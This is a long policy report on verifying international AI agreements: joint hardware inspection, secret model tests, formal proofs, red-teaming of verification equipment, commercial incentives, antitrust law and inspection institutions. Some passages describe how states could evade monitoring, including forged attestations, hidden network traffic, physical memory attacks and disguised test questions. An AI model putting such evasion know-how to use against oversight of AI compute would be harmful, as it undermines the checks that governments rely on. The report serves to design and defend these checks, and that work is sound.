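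A device must stay unaltered after it passes inspection. If the Prover and the Verifier inspect it in turn, whichever side has it last can modify it after the other's inspection. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a joint hardware facility where both sides examine each device at the same time. Both would then watch the device on its way to the site where they install it, and sensors would monitor it after that.

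### Containers for military chips

The two sides could use the same joint facility to check and seal the shipping containers proposed earlier for military AI chips. After taking a container away, an army would route the sensors' reports through its own network to hide where they came from.

The agreement could require the army to bring a container back for inspection if the container lost contact for more than a set time. That rule would be hardest to follow in a crisis, when a unit might need radio silence and the other side would be most worried about a container that had stopped reporting.

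Repairs are also difficult because nobody may open the container outside the joint facility. Suppose it holds 200 chips, the army needs 180, and ten fail each year. The container would have to go back there after about two years. More spare chips would allow more time between repairs, but the army would pay for hardware it didn't yet need.

Armies might also refuse to provide the detailed records that a neutral data centre would check. Harack and colleagues suggest a narrower deal in which containers run only finished models, and all major training takes place at large sites whose locations both sides know. They argue that this could discourage a surprise attack, since an attacker could destroy the training sites but would probably miss some of the containers. The deal makes sense only if both states believe that training new models, rather than using existing ones, could shift the balance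 of power. Because the idea is so speculative, a civilian agreement should not have to wait for it.

### Checking the checker

Suppose the Verifier says that its secret test measures whether a military model would help someone build a biological weapon, but it hides pictures of tanks in a new camouflage pattern among the questions. If the result revealed whether the model recognised the tanks, the Verifier would learn about a weakness in the Prover's army. The Prover therefore has good reason to demand to see the test, but the Verifier has to keep it secret.

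The usual compromise is to let both sides read the program and hide only the content. They review the code that loads the model, gives it the questions, scores the answers and releases the result. If the code sends out anything except the agreed verdict, the Prover can refuse to run it. This review would catch a program that copied the model's weights, but it would not reveal the pictures of tanks.

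A clear scoring rule limits what those pictures can achieve. Suppose the model fails if it gives dangerous answers to more than 50 of 1,000 questions, and only the verdict leaves the building. One hidden question can then change the verdict only if the model gives exactly 50 dangerous answers to the other 999, so the Verifier would almost never learn how the model answered it. A rule that fails the model for one dangerous answer would give the Verifier far more information, so the Prover should examine the scoring rule as carefully as the code.

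The meta-evaluations that Harack and colleagues propose could use open tests as a reference to check what a secret test measures. For example, the two sides could run the secret test on two public models that differ only in their knowledge of biology. If the test measures knowledge of biology, as the Verifier says, the scores should differ. They could then run it on two models that differ only in their ability to recognise vehicles, which should score about the same. They could also replace the hidden questions with public ones written for the same declared purpose. A sharp change in the results would suggest that the declared purpose is false.

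A cheating Verifier could design a test to pass all the public checks. Harack and colleagues would make this riskier by having the Verifier commit to the test's content before learning which checks the test will face. Each new check would surprise a cheater only once, so someone would have to keep writing new ones. Experts from neutral states might also be allowed to read more of the test than the Prover can. These measures might not expose a single bad question among a thousand, so open scoring code and short results are probably better protection. Content checks are most useful for catching a test that is mostly about something else.

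### What a mathematical proof of the code would add

Reviewers can miss mistakes, and testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A program that compares two 256-bit hashes has 2^512 possible input pairs, far too many to test. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets a written specification for every possible input. A computer can check each step of the proof.

Computer-checked proofs suit two states that distrust each other, because each can check a proof on its own computer with its own software. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, or whether an AI system did. By late 2026, AI systems could produce very long proofs of this kind, which had previously taken specialists years. That removes much of the expense that made verified code rare.

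Requiring formal proofs for the small programs that everything else depends on should now be practical. Cankaya's draft lists suitable tasks, including comparing bits, reading file headers and confirming that both sides have signed a piece of code before it runs. According to the draft, formal proof is feasible only for very small systems. As proofs become easier to produce, that limit should rise, perhaps enough to cover the software that manages keys or erases memory. But neither Amodo nor Lucid Computing mentions such proofs in describing its pilot, so the benefit has yet to be realized.

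A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification. If engineers prove that a program always outputs "pass" or "fail", the program could still return "pass" whenever the model recognised a tank. The two sides would therefore also have to agree on exactly what each output may depend on. Nobody can yet write a specification precise enough for a proof of a rule such as "the model gives no dangerous help".

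The proof also depends on the chip carrying out its instructions correctly. A tampered chip could run proven code and still leak secrets through its timing or power use. AI-assisted proof therefore makes the software much easier to trust but adds little trust in the hardware, which is another reason to run the proven code on simple chips that inspectors can examine.

### What a red team has to show

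As with confidential computing, the red team needs resources like those of a government. Cankaya's draft assumes that each side is a state working together with all its companies, and that it has the best hacking skills in the world. Such an attacker can interfere with suppliers and tamper with equipment during construction or repair. The red team also has to play both a Prover trying to hide forbidden work and a Verifier trying to steal secrets.

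Protection against leaks has to be much stricter than protection against cheating, because a Verifier that copies the model weights once still has them after it is caught. A Prover that wants to cheat for months has to avoid detection every time, so the red team should measure how often each attack goes unnoticed, as well as whether it can work at all.

A red team may find no flaws because the system is strong or because the team isn't very good. To tell the difference, the organisers could secretly plant ten flaws in the system. If the team found only four of them, its failure to find any that were already there would not be reassuring.

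Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* has the clearest plan for independent attacks. Lucid is installing equipment on two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters. The institute plans the attacks, which include faked reports and power readings, hidden network traffic and physical tampering. Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. Before testing begins, both agree on the rules for publishing the results, including failures.

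| Claim under attack | Evidence | Target that Lucid has set |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | An identity anchored in the hardware, with audits of the location | Detect an unauthorised move |
| How the chips are used | A signed declaration of each job, compared with power and network readings | Estimate computation from power with at most 10 percent error; detect traffic above approved limits |
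| Which model is loaded | Attestation from the processors | None listed |

Lucid also aims to fix every serious flaw the red team finds. The project is due to last 18 months. Amodo described the testbed as already operating, but Lucid's announcement describes the project as just starting and reports no results.

The targets are modest. A 10 percent error on 16 chips is the work of fewer than two chips, but at a site with 100,000 chips it would be the work of 10,000. A more serious gap is that the project lacks a target for detecting a swapped model, since states would care a great deal about whether the model had been swapped. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has solved how to scale up from two servers and that the system is not ready for a treaty. The project could still fill a need. Lucid cites a progress report in which Amodo rates adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the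 field and finds that red-teaming of recomputation has not begun.

The rule on publishing failures may be the hardest part to apply to states. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by NIST could do the red-teaming. An intelligence agency has the right skills, but it might keep any serious flaw it found secret to use against the other side, so its approval would reassure only its own government.

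Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, reduce this problem. Harack and colleagues propose substantial prizes for anyone who finds an important flaw in an open design. Only the first person to report a flaw would be paid, which encourages quick reporting, and the prizes could grow with each new version. An intelligence agency might value a secret flaw more than any prize, but it would lose its advantage once an outsider reported the same flaw and engineers fixed it. The organisers could delay publishing the flaw until it was fixed.

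Public contests have worked well for cryptography, where the attack on the signature scheme HAWK came before anyone depended on it. A contest for verification equipment would be harder to run because contestants need hardware to attack. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers qualified researchers free use of a test space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find. The test space has one cabinet, and Lucid does not guarantee any AI chips.

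An international version would need identical equipment in several countries, so that American and Chinese teams could attack the same design without sending their best people or tools abroad. Each team might still hold back its strongest attack, but the other team, or an outsider hoping for a prize, might find and report the same flaw.

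## What companies will build for their customers and what they will not

Companies already sell some of the technology that verification needs, because their own customers want evidence too. The idea of building on this goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Brundage, Avin and colleagues published in April 2020. It had nearly 60 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and Amodo traces the whole field back to it. The paper argued that a developer's published principles could not earn trust, because outsiders could not tell whether the company followed them. It proposed that developers instead make claims that others could test against evidence.

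One of the paper's hardware proposals was to bring secure enclaves, which then existed mainly on ordinary processors, to AI chips. Nvidia now sells AI chips with enclaves, because customers pay to keep their data private. Another proposal was for a developer to measure the computation in a single project very precisely and report how well the method worked. Few customers care how many operations went into a model, and precise public accounts of a training run are still rare.

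### What customers pay for

Harack expects verification to help companies sell AI, since customers could learn exactly which model is answering them and be more confident that nobody is copying their data. The market for protecting data is the best established. Both double-blind trials ran on ordinary cloud products, Microsoft's in 2024 and Google's in 2026. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), a presentation at NIST by engineers from Google, Microsoft and other companies, reported that cloud providers deploy secure hardware at scale and that customers rely on it for confidentiality. These companies are describing a market they sell in, but they have also spent real money on it.

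Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only certain servers can read it, and does not send requests to a server whose software is missing from a public log. Researchers can examine that software, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Apple also takes high-resolution images of the servers' components before sealing the machines, and an outside observer monitors its hardware checks.

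Several of these steps resemble what researchers want for a treaty, but Apple designs the chips, issues their certificates and runs the servers. The public log makes it hard for Apple to change the software unnoticed, though users still have to trust Apple's chips to report truthfully which software they are running. Apple also doesn't charge separately for the service, so offering it shows that Apple thinks privacy helps sell phones, but is little evidence of what anyone would pay for proof.

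There is less evidence of demand for outside audits. Harack notes that developers usually let evaluators ask a model questions but not inspect its weights or training data, and argues that confidential computing would let developers safely allow more access. Google DeepMind's trial with Gemini shows that a leading developer will try this with a small model, but it was a pilot with non-profit and government evaluators rather than a purchased product. A company that arranges its own audit can choose an easy one, so audits may stay shallow unless customers, insurers or regulators specify what an audit must cover.

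### Lucid Computing as a test of demand

Lucid Computing, the company behind the European testbed, sells proof of which model ran and where. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), the company has 15 employees and closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November 2026. Its main product is an "AI Passport", a signed receipt for each inference that identifies the model and includes the results of policy checks and the machine's attestation. Lucid also keeps a register of AI chips and checks their location with a network of servers in known places.

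The funding is encouraging but weak evidence that customers want the product, because some of the investors may care about safety as well as profit. The investors include the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund and Lionheart Ventures, which has also backed Anthropic. One investor paid $249,992 for 0.24 percent of the company, which implies a value of about $104 million if the round closes in full. Lucid reports its first commercial contracts, but its revenue so far comes from engineering services and renting out computers. In April 2026 its documentation still described the product as a private alpha, an early version for selected users.

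The $13 million is also small for this kind of work. At $300,000 per employee a year, it would pay Lucid's staff for less than three years and leave nothing for chips. Cankaya's lowest estimate for putting network taps on one very large data centre was $47 million.

Lucid's other selling point is cheaper compliance. Its documentation offers evidence of compliance with at least 36 sets of rules, including European data protection law. Harack argues that one verification system could show compliance with company standards, national laws and international agreements. This saves money only if regulators accept the evidence, because a company whose regulator still insisted on its own audit would pay for both. Many rules also depend on facts that no chip can report, such as whether a company had a legal basis for collecting someone's data.

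Demand is also limited because, as Nexithon Technologies points out, a seller has little reason to build proof into its product as long as the buyer is liable when something goes wrong. For example, a hospital might be fined because its supplier processed records in the wrong country, while the supplier would lose only a customer. Contracts or laws that made the supplier pay would give it its own reason to want the evidence.

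### Where the incentive stops

| | Commercial customer | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely attacker** | Criminals, other users of the same cloud, a dishonest employee | A government working with its companies, in buildings it controls |
| **Whom it trusts** | The chip maker, and usually the cloud provider | Nobody under the other government's authority |
| **Secrecy it needs** | Enough to protect customers' data and business secrets | Enough to protect military uses and model weights for years |
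| **Work it must check** | Its own jobs | Nearly all large-scale computing in the other country |
| **Who pays** | The customer, through the price | Mostly governments and philanthropists |

The most important difference between a customer and a rival state is whom each can trust. Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* explains how a customer can download the evidence behind a passport and check it without relying on Lucid, but the customer still has to trust a chip maker such as AMD or Intel. A bank can reasonably do that, because AMD has little to gain from helping someone rob it. A rival state has to assume that the chip maker might obey its own government.

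Chip makers also decide which attacks they will defend against. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data travelling between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract signing keys and forge attestations. AMD and Intel responded that such physical attacks were outside the scope of their protections. That is a reasonable commercial decision, but these are the attacks a Prover could most easily make on machines in its own building.

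An American law of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the data is stored abroad, so a European ministry that rents computers from one of these companies has reason to want protection from its own supplier. Such customers could push the industry towards attestation that works without the cloud provider's help. They would do less to reduce the dependence on chip makers, because most of them would still be using American chips.

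Another problem is that a cheater would not buy the product. If 80 percent of the 4.3 million declared chips in the imaginary ledger carried perfect attestations, the other 860,000 would remain unchecked, more than eight times the number missing from the ledger.

Covering the rest would also cost far more than protecting selected jobs. If protection slows a chip by up to 5 percent and computing costs $2 per chip-hour, the lost computing is worth up to $876 per chip a year. A company that protects 100 chips would lose at most $88,000 a year, while a state that protected all 4.3 million would lose up to $3.8 billion, and most of those chips' users would not have asked for the protection.

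Customers sometimes want a company to delete data that a Verifier needs. Private Cloud Compute deletes a user's data after answering the request, and Harack expects states that import AI to want services that can prove they retain nothing. But recomputation needs the original prompt and answer, and a commitment to files is useless once they are deleted. One compromise would be to encrypt the records under a key that the customer holds and keep them for a fixed period. The customer would then have to cooperate in any inspection, and many customers would see that as a worse product.

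### Why chip makers might resist

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sets out what would be needed before governments could rely on controls in chips. The chips would have to resist even attackers with the resources of a state, and the controls must not leak the chip owners' secrets. Both requirements would make chips more expensive to design. If stronger protection added $100 to the cost of each chip, a company that sold five million chips a year would spend $500 million a year on something few buyers had requested. It would be even less willing to spend that money if its competitors did not have to do the same.

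Chip makers also risk losing sales if a feature looks like a tool of one government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia publicly denied that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware. After that, an American company might reasonably worry that any new reporting feature would frighten Chinese customers, even one meant to reassure both sides.

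Chip makers have good reason to protect their trade secrets by keeping foreign inspectors out of their factories, but publishing the design of one small security component exposes much less. Cloud companies have already persuaded them to do this, because they buy chips from several suppliers and want to check them all in the same way. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia helped to develop Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that proves its identity and measures its software at start-up. The cloud companies' commercial interest therefore extends to one of the components that Baker and colleagues want both states to be able to study, but it has not extended to proving that the factory followed the design.

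### Companies that want their rivals bound too

AI developers have their own reasons to want stronger verification. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes, a company that has to follow rules wants its rivals to follow them too. Harack adds that an AI disaster could damage the whole industry, whichever company caused it. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

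A company might want such a system and still not build it. Suppose development would cost $300 million and the result would be worth $100 million to each of five developers. The system would be worth $500 million to the five together, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $200 million. Each would prefer to wait for another to build it, which helps explain why AI companies' employees have turned to the government.

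*Pacing the Frontier*, a short public statement dated 28 July 2026, warns that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask for a pause now.

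The "Pacing the Frontier" petition had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of that day's list by the GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. By 4 August more than 1,300 people had signed, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a statement from a member of Congress. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

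The signatories were unusually senior but made up a small share of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Not signing doesn't show opposition, since many employees work in sales or administration and some may never have seen the text.

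Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic linked the request to its own research on AI that improves itself. In the endorsements that thezvi quotes, neither company promised money, chips or access to a data centre. Lending a few racks for an independent test would have shown more commitment and been much more useful to engineers.

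The statement drew several criticisms. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed it but thought it played down the danger, and would have preferred it to refer to an option to stop. Tim Fist objected that it specified no interventions. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language careful and slightly vague. Vague wording probably attracted more signatures, as thezvi argues, but it also gives officials little to act on. A reader of thezvi's post doubted that the statement would change policy at all, because the US government is reluctant to give international bodies a say over important military technology.

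A slowdown would also threaten large economic interests. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. An international effort to build verification tools partly addresses the fear about China, but it does little for investors, who would lose money in a verified slowdown too.

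One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, suggested that companies start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws similarly called on the leading developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing.

### The antitrust dispute

Companies that agreed to pause AI development together could break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. But they hold a few kinds illegal whatever the reasons for them, such as agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat a coordinated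 pause this way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a proposal by Alaga and Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities and stop work when a model fails. A company that decides this alone runs little risk, because it has made no agreement with its competitors. If each company signs a contract with the same auditor, one company's failed test can halt work at another, which looks more like a joint restriction. A formal pact between the companies carries the most risk.

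A pause is more likely to hold if the companies define their commitments, verify each other's compliance and punish violations. But those same terms would help to prove in court that an agreement existed and what it required.

A concern for safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to worse and more dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI. But even a company that expected to win could face years of litigation, the possibility of triple damages and separate cases from state attorneys general.

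Uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from cooperating even without a lawsuit. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say privately that their companies' lawyers are a main reason for not collaborating more. In late 2024, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an American think tank, responded by requesting clear legal protection for joint work on AI safety and security. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division warned AI companies about sharing information and collaborating unlawfully.

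In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. These remarks show a shared wish to slow down, but the consumers will have to prove that the companies agreed to do it.

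Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration opposed the companies' request for a broad exemption and called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). The suspicion is understandable, because the largest developers would benefit from rules that stopped smaller ones from catching up.

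Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another thought a standards organisation could address safety within existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

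That view is probably right for preparatory work. Jointly testing a network tap or agreeing on a format for chip records does not limit what anyone produces. Under a 1984 US law, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and ventures that notify the government can avoid triple damages. The companies would still have to keep their product plans out of the discussions. Antitrust is therefore a weak reason not to develop the tools, though it is a serious objection to a private agreement to pause.

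Antitrust law should also matter less for an agreement between states. Felstead points out that a company obeying a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. American developers would be in that position if the United States and China agreed on a limit and Congress wrote it into law. Companies may therefore find it legally safer to help prepare for a treaty than to create a private substitute for one.

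### Using procurement, standards and regulation

Governments buy a lot of cloud computing, so they could choose products that move commercial technology closer to what a treaty needs. The most useful purchasing requirements would also benefit ordinary buyers, who would then share the cost.

| Requirement in a contract | Benefit to the buyer | Possible use in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can rebuild the software exactly | It can confirm that the supplier runs the published code | Each state can examine the code and compile its own copy |
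| The buyer can check attestations itself | It depends less on the cloud provider | The Verifier does not need a service that the Prover controls |
| The supplier commits to records of each job and keeps them for a set time | It has evidence if there is a dispute | Inspectors can select work to rerun |
| The supplier can repeat a job with identical results | It can check that it got the model it paid for | A cheater cannot hide messages in rounding differences |

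American federal agencies generally have to buy cryptographic products that independent laboratories have tested against a NIST standard, FIPS 140. The lowest of its four levels requires little physical protection, while equipment at the highest must erase its keys when it detects an attempt to open it. A similar scale for AI hardware would let a bank buy one level of protection and a defence ministry a higher one. It would also give chip makers a reason to defend against physical attacks, which they now treat as out of scope. Even the top level might not withstand a foreign intelligence agency with months to attack it, so a treaty would need further tests.

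Open standards would help equipment from different suppliers work together, but states would still have to decide whom to trust. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry's standards body, describes attestation that still relies on a certificate from the device's vendor. A better standard for states would accept signatures from several independent authorities and let each side choose its own cryptography.

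In the 2000s, China developed its own version of the Trusted Computing Group's security chip, using Chinese cryptographic methods, to avoid depending on the foreign design. The group's later standard allowed manufacturers to support Chinese methods as well. The two sides did not have to trust the same chip, and engineers could still write software for both. This is a partial precedent for AI verification, which could use the same approach for the format of attestations and chip records, where the states would give up little by agreeing.

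Regulation can solve the problem of companies waiting for each other to act first. If every cloud provider has to offer evidence of location and model identity, no company loses customers by adding the cost to its prices. Regulators should be careful about specifying a particular technology, because the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 showed how quickly a technology can become outdated. Rules that state what a buyer must be able to check would leave engineers free to replace the method.

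### How commercial products could create false confidence

A government may assume that a product that works well for customers is ready to verify a treaty. Labels such as "confidential", "verified" and "attested" encourage this assumption because they do not specify which attackers the product can resist. If a rival had learned to forge its machines' signatures, its data centres could have valid certificates that showed only that those machines had reported the right software. A minister who learned of the certificates might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that someone had checked the data centres.

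Lucid's researchers acknowledge that its passport covers only enrolled hardware, so it cannot reveal a secret cluster. The passport also uses the Ed25519 signature method, according to Lucid Computing's *AI Passports*. Ed25519 relies on an elliptic curve of about 256 bits, the kind that Valsorda suspects is no longer safe. Lucid can replace the method in its own software, but customers who keep old passports as evidence would also need proof of when Lucid issued them.

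Commercial success could also make it harder to fund stronger systems. Legislators who see a growing market for verified AI may assume that companies will solve the remaining problems, even though no customer is asking for protection against the chip maker. A state that could defeat the commercial system would have an incentive to encourage this belief and to propose that system for a treaty.

Suppliers could reduce the danger by publishing which attacks each product has withstood. A supplier might state on the label that a red team attacked the product over the network for three months without success, and that nobody tested it against physical tampering. A hospital could then buy the product with confidence, and a treaty negotiator would know to ask for a different product.

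## Who would run verification, and who pays for the groundwork

Someone has to send the inspectors, keep the records and decide what a failed check means, regardless of who builds the equipment. Nuclear arms control offers three models. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Brazil and Argentina founded a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991. Most other states let the IAEA, an international body, inspect their civilian nuclear plants.

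| | Direct checks | Joint agency | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who inspects** | Each state's own officials | Officials from each state inspect the other's sites for the agency | The body's own staff, from many countries |
| **Who sees the data** | The two governments | The agency and the two governments | Mainly the staff, who report to member states |
| **Who settles disputes** | The two governments | A commission with equal numbers from each side, then the governments | A board of member states, by vote |
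| **How fast it acts** | Quick to raise an alarm, with no deadline for settling it | Quick to establish facts, but may deadlock on what they mean | Often slow, unless the treaty sets deadlines |

With direct checks, a government gets its evidence from its own people, so it has the least reason to doubt that evidence. But nobody can overrule the two governments when they disagree. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, the treaty's joint commission never resolved the matter, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

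ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Each government appoints two of the four members of its commission, so neither can outvote the other. The agency has lasted for 35 years, but its founders had an easier task than the United States and China would. Relations between Brazil and Argentina had been improving for years, and the IAEA inspects the same plants, which gives both governments an outside opinion.

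The IAEA's board can find by majority vote that a state has broken its obligations, and can report the state to the UN Security Council. This can take years. An opposition group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002, but the board did not find Iran in breach until September 2005 or report it to the Council until February 2006. In a dispute between the United States and China, the Council could do little, because both can veto its decisions. International inspectors also have to negotiate with states over what they can see. In 2004, Brazil would not let the IAEA see its centrifuges, and the two sides agreed on checks that kept most of the machinery hidden.

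Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI needs an international institution, but they think one is especially valuable when three or more states have complicated procedures to run. Even a US–Chinese agreement might qualify because, as IFP points out, developers from both countries use large amounts of compute in third countries, whose governments would have to let inspectors in.

States could also verify each other indirectly. An international organisation would check whether each state had written the agreed rules into its own law, as already happens in civil aviation. National regulators would inspect the companies. Harack and colleagues expect Provers to prefer this because it keeps foreigners further from their secrets, and Verifiers to dislike it because the information is less reliable.

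The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the US House of Representatives, gives an idea of what the national layer might look like. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organisations" to assess how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risks. It could revoke a licence if an organisation lost its independence from the industry or if its methods became obsolete. These rules address the worry that companies would choose lenient auditors. China would worry instead about the US government deciding who could hold a licence.

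### A monitoring system that runs without its treaty

A verification body can start work before its treaty takes effect. The comprehensive nuclear test ban enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not. But in November 1996, the states that had signed it set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to build the monitoring network. About nine-tenths of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories are now certified, and the network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Member states pay roughly $130 million a year for the Commission, which sends them the data and leaves each government to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

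Until the treaty is in force, it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site, and members can stop sharing data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range in August 2019, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data, and Russia said that sharing it was voluntary.

An AI agreement could have a similar commission, which would collect cryptographic commitments to chip registers and run a shared test site while legislatures debated ratification. It would depend more on goodwill than the seismic network does, because a seismic station can record an explosion in another country, while the commission would see almost nothing without access to data centres. It would therefore have to start with sites that states volunteered. The commission would still learn from those sites how often false alarms occur, and staff from both countries would get practice in handling them together.

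### One alarm under three arrangements

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^25 operations, and a declared site has 100,000 chips. One night, four of 300 sampled answers fail their reruns. All four come from the same hall of 2,000 chips, and all fail again on chips of the same type. If honest answers fail 0.1 percent of the time, four or more failures would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 nights. The operator says technicians forgot to declare a software update they had installed, which would explain the failures, but an undeclared model would explain them too.

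The urgency depends on what else is happening at the site. Under the assumptions used for the chip ledger, 2,000 chips would take about 145 days to reach the limit. If the hall is only the visible part of a project that uses the whole site, the project could reach the limit in less than three days.

Under direct checks, the Verifier's technicians report to their own capital the next morning. Officials there decide whether to raise the matter, and their decision may depend on relations between the two governments that week. If they raise it, they can ask for an explanation and then demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a site they find suspicious. Inspectors might reach the hall within days. Suppose they find that the update explains three of the four failures, and the operator blames the fourth on a faulty chip. The Verifier then has to accept this or accuse the other state of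 cheating, and no third party can judge which is right.

In a joint agency, duty officers from both countries see the alarm at the same time, so neither government can say that the other invented it. A mixed team visits the hall and writes a single account of the facts. The two governments would then argue about the fourth failure from the same evidence. But if the commission splits two to two on whether the failure was a violation, the dispute goes back to the governments, much as it would under direct checks.

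An international body would send inspectors from third countries, and its board could reach a finding that neither rival could block alone. The delay need not be as long as in the Iranian case. Under the test-ban treaty, a council of 51 states would have 96 hours to decide on a request for an inspection. Approval would require 30 votes, and inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. Six days would be fast enough if the problem was confined to one hall, but a project using the whole site would need only three.

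The agreement could require the operator to preserve its records and pause the affected hall as soon as an alarm is confirmed, without anyone having to make an accusation. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 2,000 chips for six days would cost about $580,000. Idling the whole site would cost about $29 million, so that step should require more evidence, such as failures in several halls.

If the evidence stays ambiguous, the two sides could turn to the human assessors that Harack and colleagues propose for neutral data centres. The agreement also has to cover refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that the agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume the refusing state was hiding something, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

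A mixture would probably work best for two rivals. Joint staff would establish the facts, assessors from an agreed list of third countries would give a finding by a fixed date, and each government would decide for itself how to respond. The assessors could not force either state to comply, but a state that rejected their finding would have to explain why to other countries as well as to its rival.

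### National programmes

A detailed American plan from IFP would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184. Only part of that money would go to verification, because it would fund all of CAISI's work, including tests of new models. CAISI would also lead an AI Verification Consortium with industry. The consortium would award grants, lend AI hardware to researchers, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a data centre designed for verification.

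The most original part of the plan is a contest in which national AI institutes and companies each get a cluster of less than one megawatt, or at most about 700 H100s. The teams run real AI workloads and make mock agreements with each other. They win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team broke one. This would test the equipment and give the organisers practice in judging disputed evidence. A 2010 law lets US agencies run prize competitions with private money, so CAISI could start before Congress approves a larger budget.

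IFP also wants two government research funders to set up programmes. DARPA, the military research agency that ran Project Vela under its earlier name, would build complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying science. Intelligence agencies would look for large foreign data centres, in case the United States needed an agreement before the better tools were ready.

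*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a more extreme situation, in which the US government has taken direct control of developing AGI, meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. The project would include a team working on verification technology and international standards, so that its leaders could still choose an agreement over a race. This is a sensible precaution, but a rival would have good reason to distrust equipment from the organisation it was racing against. One of the American nuclear weapons laboratories might be a better place for the team. Specialists from these laboratories helped prepare the 1988 experiment with the Soviet Union and already know how to work with secret material. China would still need its own laboratory to examine whatever they built.

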